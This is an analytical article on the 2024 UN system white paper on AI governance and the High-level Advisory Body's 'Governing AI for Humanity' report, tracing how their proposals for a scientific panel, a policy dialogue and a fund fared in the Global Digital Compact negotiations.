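# The UN System White Paper on AI Governance and the Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body

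## What is the UN system white paper on AI governance, and what did it find?

The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) is a 57-page study of the rules and institutions that UN agencies already had and could apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The Board is where the heads of those agencies coordinate their work, and more than 40 agencies contributed to the paper between October 2023 and April 2024. They offered it as a contribution to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that a group of outside experts, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, was preparing at about the same time. Both groups dealt with international governance, meaning the treaties, standards, institutions and procedures through which countries jointly manage a technology that crosses their borders.

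The white paper came from UN system entities and binds no government. These entities are the departments, funds, programmes and specialized agencies that work under mandates from Member States, the governments that belong to the UN. Examples are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which develops technical standards, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. Only Member States can adopt resolutions and compacts. Outside advisers, such as the 39 members of the Advisory Body, serve in a personal capacity and can only make recommendations.

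### Request and approval

The Secretary-General chairs the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which has 31 members. Two committees support it. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) coordinates policy, and the High-level Committee on Management coordinates administration. HLCP set up the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI in October 2020, led jointly by ITU and UNESCO. It was a temporary body of nearly 50 entities, according to the CEB's *Artificial intelligence* page, and its mandate ended in October 2025. Before the white paper, the group had turned UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into principles for the UN's own use of AI.

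The request for the paper came from a joint session of the two committees in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023, co-chaired by Inger Andersen of the UN Environment Programme and Catherine Pollard, the UN's under-secretary-general for management. The Board issued the outcome as CEB/2023/7, the *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023). Members discussed which existing UN institutions might hold lessons for AI and asked the working group for an analytical paper on the subject, according to the CEB's *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2024). They also created a separate task force on how UN entities should use AI. When the CEB discussed the matter in November, its members wanted an analysis of the "pros and cons" of existing institutional frameworks, according to its *Summary of deliberations* (2023).

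HLCP debated a full draft on 11 and 12 March 2024. Members strongly supported it and raised further risks, including effects on financial stability and international shipping. They approved it subject to final inputs, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024). Final approval came on 16 April, after a system-wide consultation. That date is on the cover of the unedited text, the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024). CEB members discussed AI governance in Santiago on 2 and 3 May, and the UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2024) cites the paper as a sign that different parts of the UN system had important contributions to make. The Board endorsed the paper electronically, outside the meeting. The edited version is dated 9 August.

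Governments had no vote at any of these stages. When a committee of Member States reviewed the Board's annual report that year, a delegation asked for more information on the working group's timelines (United Nations, 2024). By approving the paper, the entities accepted a description of their own work, and the published method mentions no outside reviewer.

### How the working group gathered its evidence

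The working group began with desk research in early October 2023. Several scholars had already proposed new international bodies for AI, often modeled on existing agencies, and the group used those proposals to decide which institutions to study. At the same time, it sent a survey to 57 UN system entities, and 45 replied.

The group then interviewed ten of the respondents by video for 45 to 60 minutes each, choosing them for the relevance and depth of their survey answers. It looked for entities that had instruments on AI or related subjects, had experience with comparable global problems, or planned to work on the risks that ranked highest in the survey. Interviewees saw the main questions in advance. The group coded the interview notes by theme and looked for trends in the survey responses.

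Most survey respondents said the UN system should prioritize the AI risks of data bias, discrimination and a deepening digital divide. AI-generated misinformation and disinformation came next, followed by rapid deployment without adequate safeguards and by cybersecurity. Almost every entity named the capacity of public administrations as a priority for action, ahead of AI literacy and digital public infrastructure. Thirty-seven entities were using AI themselves or exploring it, and about three quarters of those had internal guidelines.

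This ranking is better evidence of what UN entities consider their responsibility than of how large each risk is. The annexes do not include the questionnaire or the number of votes for each risk, so readers cannot tell what options respondents had or how close the ranking was. The International Maritime Organization is not among the 45 listed respondents, although the working group later used it as one of its three regulatory models, so the passage on shipping presumably rests on desk research.

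### The instruments

The working group used "instrument" for almost any text that sets or supports a norm, from treaties to standards and policy guidance. Respondents identified over 50 instruments, and the group sorted them by how directly they concern AI. An annex lists them and marks those that bind the states that have ratified them. A row-by-row count of the annex gives the following breakdown.

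| Category | Rows in the annex | Marked as binding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On AI | 18 | 0 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| On areas related to AI | 24 | 5 | Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works |
| Applicable to AI | 30 | 20 | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights |

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to disassembly, and UNESCO has used it to build a readiness assessment that helps governments look for gaps in their laws, skills and infrastructure. The agency was piloting the assessment in 50 countries in 2024. In Chile, it led to a recommendation to update the laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The Berne Convention governs copyright, which became an AI issue once companies trained language models on protected works. The Covenant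 contains duties on privacy, free expression and fair trial. The working group treated this kind of human rights law as technology-neutral, meaning that it already applies to governments that use AI, though officials may need guidance on how to interpret it.

No instrument in the table that deals specifically with AI is marked as binding, and the binding law consists mostly of general treaties that governments wrote for other purposes. The working group also found no internationally coordinated way for people harmed by AI to seek redress, and it saw a case for common minimum safety standards and certification, particularly for high-risk systems.

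To learn how agreements succeed, the UN System White Paper on AI Governance examined some that are unrelated to AI, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. Both addressed specific matters, such as the chemicals in refrigerators or the sale of tobacco to minors, and both rested on agreed science. The white paper inferred that governments might make faster progress on particular uses of AI than on the technology as a whole.

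The working group stated that it did not intend the inventory to be "a qualitative assessment of the instruments", a legal analysis, or a comparison with instruments from outside the UN. The entries are very uneven. They include human rights treaties, a UNICEF website, a manifesto on children's data and a regional index of AI development, while a single row covers more than 100 ITU standards. The annex also marks the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction as binding, although it is a voluntary agreement that states do not ratify.

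The entities reported on themselves, which made it easy to praise their own work. The working group that UNESCO co-led, for example, called UNESCO's Recommendation the "first global gold standard on AI ethics". There is some evidence that the texts have been used. Scotland drew on UNICEF's guidance on AI and children in its AI strategy, and the international police organization INTERPOL tested a UN toolkit on AI in policing with 15 law enforcement agencies. But for most entries, the annex shows only that a text exists and that an entity considered it relevant.

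### The institutional models

The working group next asked what an international system for AI would have to do, and which existing bodies did something similar. It looked at establishing scientific consensus, setting norms, monitoring compliance, and helping countries that lack the means to develop AI.

The group's main example of scientific consensus was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which regularly assesses the evidence for its 195 member governments. The group concluded that an independent, multidisciplinary body of experts gives an issue legitimacy and makes it easier for countries to agree on action. It saw a particular need for such a body in AI because a small number of organizations, chiefly companies, control much of the information about research and safety, and their announcements can feed market hype. It also noted that the IPCC did not create political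 will by itself, since it followed years of environmental diplomacy that began with the Stockholm conference of 1972. The IPCC's members are governments, which makes it an awkward example of independence, and the group did not discuss how much control governments should have over a scientific body for AI.

The UN System White Paper on AI Governance used the nuclear, aviation and maritime agencies as models for monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies, under legally binding agreements, that states keep their non-proliferation commitments. It reports breaches to the UN Security Council, which can enforce those commitments. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote of its Council, and states must comply unless they register disapproval or give notice that their own rules differ. The organization audits states but has no power to punish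 them. Its standards have force because national authorities apply them. The United States, for instance, can bar non-compliant flights from its airspace. The International Maritime Organization likewise audits states against its standards and leaves enforcement to national law.

The UN Chief Executives Board paper treats the regulation of aircraft and fissile material as an imperfect guide to regulating AI. Governments spent decades agreeing on what makes aviation, shipping and nuclear energy safe, and an aeroplane that fails to meet the criteria is not allowed to fly. They have no comparable agreement on AI. Countries differ on safety thresholds and on how to regulate, while companies release new models at a record rate.

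AI systems are also harder to inspect than aircraft or fissile material, which are physical objects that an inspector can locate before anyone uses them. AI systems are diffuse and decentralized, and some are open-source, so anyone can obtain and alter them. The working group explained in an annex that compressed versions of a model can run on an ordinary laptop, which makes it hard to track every copy. No one can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model and set a safety threshold for each.

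This reasoning is stronger for finished models than for the industry that makes them. Elsewhere, the working group described a supply chain in which chips come from a few companies and countries, and most of the leading hardware, cloud and model companies are based in a handful of states. This concentration might give inspectors a place to start, as the scarcity of fissile material does, but the group did not pursue the idea. It proposed borrowing more practical lessons from the three agencies: how many auditors they need and with what skills, what goes on the checklist, what follows a failed audit, and how long a standard takes to agree, which can be several years.

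The working group studied CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as examples of pooled resources. CERN practises open science, and its 23 member states share annual costs of more than 1 billion Swiss francs, which one country or a few could not meet alone. The group saw a parallel in AI research, where industry had produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and universities three. The Global Fund, a public-private partnership founded in 2002, ties part of its money to demonstrated results and lets bodies in the recipient countries manage programmes because they know local conditions. The group concluded from these cases that international cooperation could fund neutral research on AI uses in areas such as health and climate. It did not estimate what a shared facility would cost or say who should fund it.

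No single body performed all these functions, and the working group concluded that several entities should divide them. Its precedent was cybersecurity, where ITU helps countries with technical defences, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, the human rights office with effects on rights, and the disarmament office with the conduct of states. AI touches enough fields to make a similar division plausible. This arrangement also suits the entities best, because it leaves every existing mandate in place. The group did not compare it with a new central agency on cost, speed or any other common measure.

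### The recommendations

The paper ends with six general recommendations for the UN system and the Advisory Body, and nine specific ones for the UN system. The first general recommendation is that AI governance within the UN should rest on the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, with further guidance from each sector's instruments.

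The UN System White Paper on AI Governance urges those who design global arrangements to build on existing UN initiatives, institutions and expertise. One reason it gives is that new international law takes far longer to develop than new AI systems do. It also claims that the necessary functions "have already been tested by the entities surveyed". The survey shows that entities perform such functions, mostly in other fields, but it doesn't show how well they would perform them for AI. According to the summary of the UN Chief Executives Board's April text, effective governance "could be delivered" through an ecosystem of such functions. The August version uses the firmer "should be".

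The first specific recommendation is a combined toolbox. UN entities would present their scattered instruments together and systematically, so that a government could see what exists for AI in general and for a given sector. The UN Chief Executives Board reported that HLCP members backed the idea in March as a way to avoid duplication, and that they asked the working group for a proposal on closer coordination by their next session. The recommendation adds that the UN should build on its "more impactful initiatives". Identifying those would require an assessment of quality, which the working group had declined to make.

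The working group also recommended that entities hire more AI specialists, link the online observatories that track AI policy, and invest in skills, data and computing power for countries that lack them. It proposed "sandboxes", controlled settings in which governments, companies and others could develop and test common methods of assessing AI risks.

The white paper proposes no measures against existential risks from AI, usually understood as threats to humanity's survival, or against complex AI-driven attacks on state assets. Its summary opens with global leaders' concern about existential risks, but its recommendations state only that "further deliberations are needed" on whether the UN system can play a role in addressing either danger. The published highlights of the survey do not mention existential risk. UN entities act under mandates from governments, which may partly explain this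 restraint. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head and co-lead of the working group, told HLCP in March 2024 that Member States were still discussing the gaps in AI governance, including those in international security.

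## How did the Advisory Body use the white paper, and what did it propose?

The UN agencies prepared their white paper for the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. The Secretary-General first proposed the body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and convened it on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), uses the white paper's mapping of UN instruments but draws a less favorable conclusion from it. The members made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and decided not to propose an international AI agency yet.

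### Membership and consultations

The Secretary-General chose the Advisory Body's 39 members from over 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas and James Manyika chaired the body. A small secretariat in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology supported it, and donors paid for the work.

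Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body had to deliver an analysis of options by the end of 2023 and a second report by the end of August 2024, which could include detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. The members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and "fully respect current UN structures", so they had little room to recommend taking work away from existing agencies.

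The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI finished its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in under two months. It contains five principles: AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop in step with data governance, involve all countries and many kinds of stakeholders, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments. It also lists seven functions that international institutions might perform, from assessing where AI is heading to holding states and companies to agreed norms.

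In 2024, the members consulted more than 500 experts in 18 "deep dives" on subjects from agriculture to peace and security, and received more than 250 written submissions. They also counted more than 40 meetings with governments, UN entities and other groups. The United Nations' press release on the final report (2024) puts the number of meetings at over 50 and the total number of participants at more than 2,000.

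The Envoy's office also ran two surveys for the group. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries answered the first, on risk. Seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Of the respondents, 78 percent were worried about damage to the integrity of information, while fewer than half were as worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems. The office recruited respondents mainly through its own and the members' networks, and half were from Western countries, so they are not a representative sample of experts. The second survey, on AI's benefits, closed on 21 August, four weeks before the final report came out, which was probably too late to shape the recommendations.

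The consultations changed the content in at least one respect. The members added a recommendation on data after respondents complained that the interim report had not explained how companies' handling of training data threatens rights and concentrates economic power.

The final report represents "a majority consensus". Members affirmed their broad agreement, but none had to endorse every point. The text does not identify which proposals they disagreed on.

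### The exchange with the white paper's authors

In December 2023, the inter-agency working group sent preliminary survey findings to the Advisory Body's co-chairs through the Envoy's office. The interim report appeared that month, so the findings may have come too late to affect it.

The Advisory Body's influence on the white paper is easier to trace than the reverse. The UN Chief Executives Board paper lists the seven functions from the Advisory Body's interim report in a footnote, and the working group considered them when it chose the four groups of functions to study. The working group also drew on the interim report for its list of AI risks and for its view that governance should be inclusive and adaptable.

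Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body, joined HLCP's March 2024 session by video. The UN Chief Executives Board recorded that he presented the interim report's principles and functions and said the Advisory Body was particularly interested in finance, because AI needs a great deal of capital and many governments were short of money. HLCP members thought the draft white paper fitted well with the interim report and suggested that the Advisory Body draw on the paper. The chair, Inger Andersen, stressed that the two processes were distinct. The committee then asked its secretariat to send the Advisory Body the white paper once it was final.

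The Advisory Body used the paper mainly in a four-paragraph passage on coordination inside the UN, with a footnote and a chart. The chart cites a version dated 28 February 2024, about seven weeks older than the UN Chief Executives Board text that HLCP approved in April. Elsewhere, the final report discusses many of the institutions that the working group had studied, including the nuclear and aviation agencies, CERN and the Global Fund, but does not cite the white paper. Any similarities there may exist only because both groups were reading the same proposals.

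The two documents also differ on the survey of UN entities. The white paper reports 45 replies and says the CEB saw early results on 9 November 2023. The Advisory Body dated the survey to February 2024 and reported 44 replies, although its footnote lists 45 entities. The two lists match except that the white paper has UN Tourism (the World Tourism Organization) where the final report has the World Trade Organization, perhaps because the two share initials. The Advisory Body may also have confused the date of the survey with the date of the draft.

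### Two readings of the same mapping

The Advisory Body's chart contains 27 instruments that may apply to AI in particular domains, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents that focus on AI, none of them binding. The white paper's annex shows the same main pattern, but its totals differ, partly because it has three categories and the chart has two. Four of the 23 binding instruments are World Trade Organization agreements that the published annex does not include. The chart does not mark the Chemical Weapons Convention as binding, although the treaty binds its parties.

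The working group concluded from this pattern that the UN system had "played a proactive role" and should build on what it had. There is a good case for this. The human rights treaties are already in force, and UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation on AI ethics a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and most governments began to pay attention. Sector agencies also know things that a general AI body would have to learn. For example, a health ministry that wants to test a diagnostic tool needs advice from people who understand medical products, which the World Health Organization already provides.

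The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called the same activity "ad hoc" and found that it had developed domain by domain "without an overarching strategy". The best argument for this reading is that AI crosses domains. Schools, hospitals and employment offices can all use the same language model, but a different UN agency deals with each, and no UN entity had a mandate to consider the model as a whole. The agencies also work with different national ministries, so the problem repeats inside governments. The agencies' own call for a combined toolbox and closer coordination also supports the criticism.

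The two conclusions are compatible, because agencies can act early without coordinating. The Advisory Body conceded that "with proper orchestration" the agencies' work could be an efficient route to governance in particular fields. But neither group tested its claim. A count of documents does not show whether they duplicate one another, and in this passage the Advisory Body gave no example of two UN texts that overlap or conflict. Institutional interests may have affected both conclusions. The agencies were describing their own work, and the Advisory Body, whose secretariat sat in the Envoy's office, proposed a new office in the UN Secretariat as the remedy.

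### The three gaps

The Advisory Body found three gaps in AI governance worldwide, which it called representation, coordination and implementation. The problems it identified included a lack of coordination inside the UN.

To measure representation, the Advisory Body examined seven initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. The 118 countries that took part in none included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

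This is strong evidence that a few countries wrote most of the early agreements, but weaker evidence that the other 118 had no part in AI governance, because the sample leaves out regional agreements, UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. No more than seven countries could have been in all seven initiatives, since one was a statement by the G7. The Advisory Body acknowledged that the initiatives were not always comparable. It also pointed out that even the countries that took part did so inconsistently. For example, Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul one six months later.

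The coordination gap extends to the many bodies outside the UN that write standards, conduct research or train officials. Three groups of standards organizations had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, but had not agreed on how to define common terms such as "fairness" and "safety". Businesses told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

The implementation gap is the difference between commitments and results. The members wanted better ways to hold governments and companies to their promises, and wanted more countries to have the skills, computing power and data to use AI. They found that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, though they called this a rough indicator because many such clusters lack the right chips. No international fund for AI capacity existed on the scale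 they thought necessary. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports its development goals, had paid for one digital transformation project, worth $250,000.

### The seven recommendations

In its text, the Advisory Body linked the panel, dialogue, capacity network and fund to particular gaps. The table's entries for the other three proposals are based on their stated purposes.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Main gaps |
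|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Assess the evidence on AI | Representation, coordination |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year | Representation, coordination |
| 3. Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards | Coordination |
| 4. Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | Coordination, implementation |
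| 5. Global fund | Pay for AI resources in countries that lack them | Coordination, implementation |
| 6. Data framework | Set common principles for AI training data | Coordination, implementation |
| 7. AI office | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | All three |

The scientific panel would have 30 to 50 members from a mix of disciplines, regions and genders. They would serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. Governments could nominate candidates, and experts could nominate themselves. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agreed and where they needed more research. It would also produce quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. It might meet in person twice a year, with a steering committee to set its research agenda. It would mostly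 synthesize existing research, including the international report on advanced AI safety that the United Kingdom had commissioned.

The members took inspiration from the IPCC but advised against copying it. Their panel would consist of individuals, not governments, and would reach its conclusions independently. The white paper had left open how much control governments should have over a scientific body for AI, and this proposal partly answers that question. Governments would still have some influence, through nominations and through the Secretary-General, who would review the panel after three to five years and decide whether to extend it.

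The policy dialogue would be held twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings in New York, Geneva and cities in the global South. One session could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would present their national approaches in one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute in another. Participants would compare good practice, look for ways to make national rules compatible, and discuss the panel's reports. They could also choose to share information about serious AI incidents.

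The Advisory Body left open whether all Member States would attend every session of the dialogue or only a smaller, regionally balanced group with rotating membership. The dialogue would have no power to make binding decisions, and the Advisory Body considered global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ. It hoped that regular contact would build trust and eventually lead to new norms. The risk is that governments would exchange prepared statements without changing anything.

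The standards exchange would bring together the organizations that write standards, so that they could agree on terms and find what was missing. It would not write standards itself. The capacity network would have one or two centres in each region, which would train officials and give researchers access to computing power. The members compared the network to a "distributed" CERN.

The fund is the only proposal with a substantial cost. Indicative estimates put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services and equipment. That is less than 1 percent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. The final report does not explain the basis for this range. The members had in mind small and medium-sized models, such as one that could train farmers in their own language. They did not promise access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggled to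 obtain.

For the data framework, the Advisory Body suggested that an organization such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law start a process to produce definitions, principles and model contracts for sharing training data, without creating new legal rights. The AI office would be small, report to the Secretary-General, borrow some of its staff from UN agencies, and deal with civilian uses of AI. The members separately called for clear red lines on military uses, including one against relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. They also urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

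*The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by GPD, an advocacy group that had closely supported the members' work, welcomed the process as a potentially useful opening for the UN to lead on coordination. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, Timcke (2024) argued that readers must consider more fundamental matters before they can understand the report's ambitions. The Advisory Body was open about its central compromise. Its members had hesitated between what seemed feasible and what they ideally wanted, and "resolved to do both".

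### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

This compromise is clearest in the treatment of an international AI agency. Some of those consulted wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI decided that no one had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that Member States had little interest in an expensive new organization. Feedback on the interim report also included the legal objection that an inspector would have nothing to enforce until states accepted treaty obligations.

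The US government was sceptical even of steps smaller than a new agency. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported in April 2024 on a confidential US paper that questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI. The Advisory Body aimed for what it could "realistically" achieve within a year, and US opposition would have made an agency very hard to establish because the leading AI companies are American.

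Like the working group, the members doubted that older agencies offered a good template, and they added two reasons. Companies hold much of the most powerful AI, whereas states control much of the material and infrastructure for nuclear energy. General-purpose AI also lacks the clear line that separates civil from military aviation. The members were more hopeful about bodies that work without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Its members review one another's compliance, and falling short harms a country's reputation.

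GPD and ECNL (2024) had wanted more evidence on this subject, and in April they published a study of seventeen governance mechanisms drawn from the interim report and academic literature. The study was meant to help the Advisory Body judge how well such models would work for AI and how they would affect human rights. The final report compares past institutions at some length, but mostly by their record in their own fields.

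The decision against an agency was provisional. The members named three developments that might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that no one could control or contain, the deployment of systems that no one could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in 2024 systems. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. This went further than the white paper, which only called for more deliberation on existential risk.

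This plan's weakness is its timing. The members warned that because AI is fast and opaque, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. To address this, they proposed having the scientific panel commission research on the question and letting governments share information about incidents in the policy dialogue. But they set no measurable test for any of the three developments, and they left Member States to decide whether to begin negotiations. Governments would therefore have to agree that a danger was serious enough before they could start building the institution meant to contain it.

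## How much of this reached the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact?

Member States adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. In the Pact's digital annex, the Global Digital Compact, they committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The report's other five recommendations have weaker or broader counterparts in the text. A panel, a dialogue and a fund had been in the draft Compact since 1 April, so diplomats did not take all of this from the final report.

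### The two texts and their negotiators

Member States adopted the Pact, resolution 79/1, without a vote, according to the UN's catalogue record for the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). Its subjects range from nuclear disarmament to Security Council reform, and a second annex deals with future generations. It is not a treaty, so states do not ratify it and no court can enforce it against them. It carries more weight inside the UN, because the Assembly can instruct the Secretary-General to do work, and several of the Compact's AI provisions are such instructions.

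Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact as co-facilitators. Consultations began in February 2023 and had drawn over 5,000 participants by the following April, according to *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a presentation by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Companies and civil society groups could comment, but only governments could agree on the text. Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed a last-minute amendment on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) described the amendment as playing down the role of civil society and business. The Assembly decided not to act on the proposal.

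The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, as adopted, commits governments in its AI section to establishing a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI" with balanced geographic representation, which would assess impacts, risks and opportunities. Governments also agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to "all relevant stakeholders" and held alongside existing UN meetings. They did not settle the panel's size, how to choose its members, or how often the panel or the Dialogue would meet. They asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two more co-facilitators during the session already under way, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out those terms.

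Governments encouraged partnerships to build capacity by training people and widening access to open models, data and computing power. They asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for this work and to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. This is the only mention of the Advisory Body in the AI section.

### The order of events

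The first full draft of the Compact, known as the zero draft, is dated 1 April (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024). Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory, covered the next two versions in *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) and *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). The third revision is dated 11 July (United Nations, 2024). The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft, *The Pact for the Future* (UN General Assembly, 2024), on 20 September.

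| Date | Document | Panel, dialogue and fund |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Interim report | Seven functions, including assessing where AI is heading |
| 1 April 2024 | Zero draft | Panel with six-monthly reports; yearly dialogue; fund with a $100 million target |
| 16 April | White paper approved | Case for an independent scientific body |
| 15 May | First revision | Panel extended to other emerging technologies; dialogue renamed a contact group |
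| 26 June | Second revision | Panel limited to AI; dialogue restored; dollar amount removed |
| 11 July | Third revision | Panel and dialogue close to their final wording; financing options in place of a fund |
| 19 September | Final report | Seven recommendations |
| 20–22 September | Final text tabled and adopted | Financing options to take the Advisory Body's fund proposal into account |

The final report came more than five months too late to be the source of the panel, the dialogue or the fund, but the interim report was early enough. In the interim report, of December 2023, the Advisory Body suggested that experts might assess the direction of AI about every six months, and the zero draft gave the panel the same schedule. By the final report, the Advisory Body preferred an annual report with quarterly digests. The Compact also contains a promise to "assess the future directions and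 implications" of AI systems, which is very close to the first of the interim report's functions. These similarities are good circumstantial evidence of the interim report's influence, but the zero draft's AI section does not mention the Advisory Body, and scholars had been proposing new international bodies for AI before the Advisory Body first met.

The drafters could have learned what the members were thinking in several ways. The interim report was public, and the members held dozens of meetings with governments and UN entities in 2024. The Secretary-General's technology envoy is another likely channel, because the envoy's office housed the Advisory Body's secretariat and the draft Compact dealt with the office's future. None of this shows who put the panel into the zero draft.

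The diplomats may also have influenced the Advisory Body. When its members wrote their final report, they could read public drafts that already contained a panel, a dialogue, a fund, cooperation on standards and a new Secretariat office. They recommended holding the dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, an arrangement that appeared in the July draft but not the April one. The members wanted proposals that governments would accept, so they had a reason to stay close to the negotiating text.

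The Assembly's own resolutions may also have been a source. In March 2024, it adopted a resolution led by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted one led by China on cooperation in building AI capacity. Neither is binding, but the Compact shares their emphasis on development, and governments had already agreed to that language by consensus.

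### What governments removed and added

During the negotiations, governments removed most of the detail about how the panel and the dialogue would operate. Under the zero draft, the panel would have given early warnings where necessary and supported common definitions and methods of assessing AI. The dialogue would have included experts from national AI safety institutes and promoted safety standards from the AI summits. The adopted text contains none of these provisions. Governments also changed the description of the UN's role in AI governance from "central" in April to "important" in September.

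The July draft went out under a silence procedure, in which a text is agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), published by the digital rights organization Derechos Digitales, says civil society groups understood that governments had objected. Talks therefore continued, and the reference to the Advisory Body was added to the text between 11 July and 20 September.

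The reference to the fund recommended by the Advisory Body is the clearest documented trace of that body in the Compact. Since the President tabled the text only a day after the final report came out, negotiators probably knew in advance that the report would recommend a fund. The commitment had become much weaker since April, when the draft had the Secretary-General establishing a fund with $100 million at its launch in 2025. By September, he only had to present voluntary options for the Assembly to consider.

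The OECD's policy database entry, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), makes the broader claim that the final report's recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Member States that adopted the Compact. This may be fair for the fund, but the dates rule it out for the panel and the dialogue, unless the Advisory Body's members had shared their recommendations months before publication. The entry is also unreliable on dates, because it was last updated in July 2025 but gives October 2026 as the date the Advisory Body finished its work.

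### The white paper's part

UN officials have linked the white paper to the Compact in general terms. In October 2024, ITU and UNESCO told HLCP that the working group's output, including the white paper, had been "crucial in shaping the discussions" of the Advisory Body and had also contributed to the Compact (UN Chief Executives Board, *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session*, 2024). The Board's annual report for 2024 (UN Chief Executives Board, 2025) lists AI among the work that supported governments' deliberations before the Summit. Neither document identifies a provision that came from the white paper, and in both cases UN entities were assessing their own work.

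At the same HLCP session, a much more precise claim was made about a study of how to measure progress beyond gross domestic product. The study, written by UN entities, became the basis of a policy brief by the Secretary-General, and governments then agreed in action 53 of the Pact to develop such measures. No one described a comparable series of steps for AI.

HLCP gave the white paper final approval 15 days after the zero draft appeared, so the draft cannot have drawn on the approved version. It could have drawn on an earlier version, since one dated 28 February had reached the Advisory Body. The zero draft contained a call for AI governance to promote scientific consensus, harmonize norms and build capacity, all functions that the white paper examines. But the working group had considered the interim report's functions when it chose its own, so the drafters could have taken the same ideas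 directly from the interim report.

The Compact only partly follows the white paper's main advice, to build on what UN entities already do. The zero draft contained a commitment to "adhere" to UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics and named ITU, UNESCO and WHO programmes as a basis for capacity-building. In the adopted version, governments only take the Recommendation into account, and a general reference to existing UN mechanisms replaces the list of programmes. Governments still invited UN entities to help carry out the Compact within their existing mandates.

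### What became of the seven recommendations

Most of the later information in the table comes from ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) and *Collaboration with the United Nations system* (2026), both of which ITU prepared for its governing council in spring 2026.

| Recommendation | In the Compact | Outcome | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Commitment to establish it | Adopted | 40 members; first meeting in March 2026 |
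| 2. Policy dialogue | Commitment to start it, with no set frequency | Adopted with less detail | First session in Geneva in July 2026 |
| 3. Standards exchange | Call for standards organizations to cooperate | Changed | Database of over 800 standards and publications |
| 4. Capacity development network | Support for partnerships and existing mechanisms | Changed | Separate UN programmes, such as ITU's AI Skills Coalition |
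| 5. Global fund | Request for voluntary financing options | Deferred | Options due by September 2025 |
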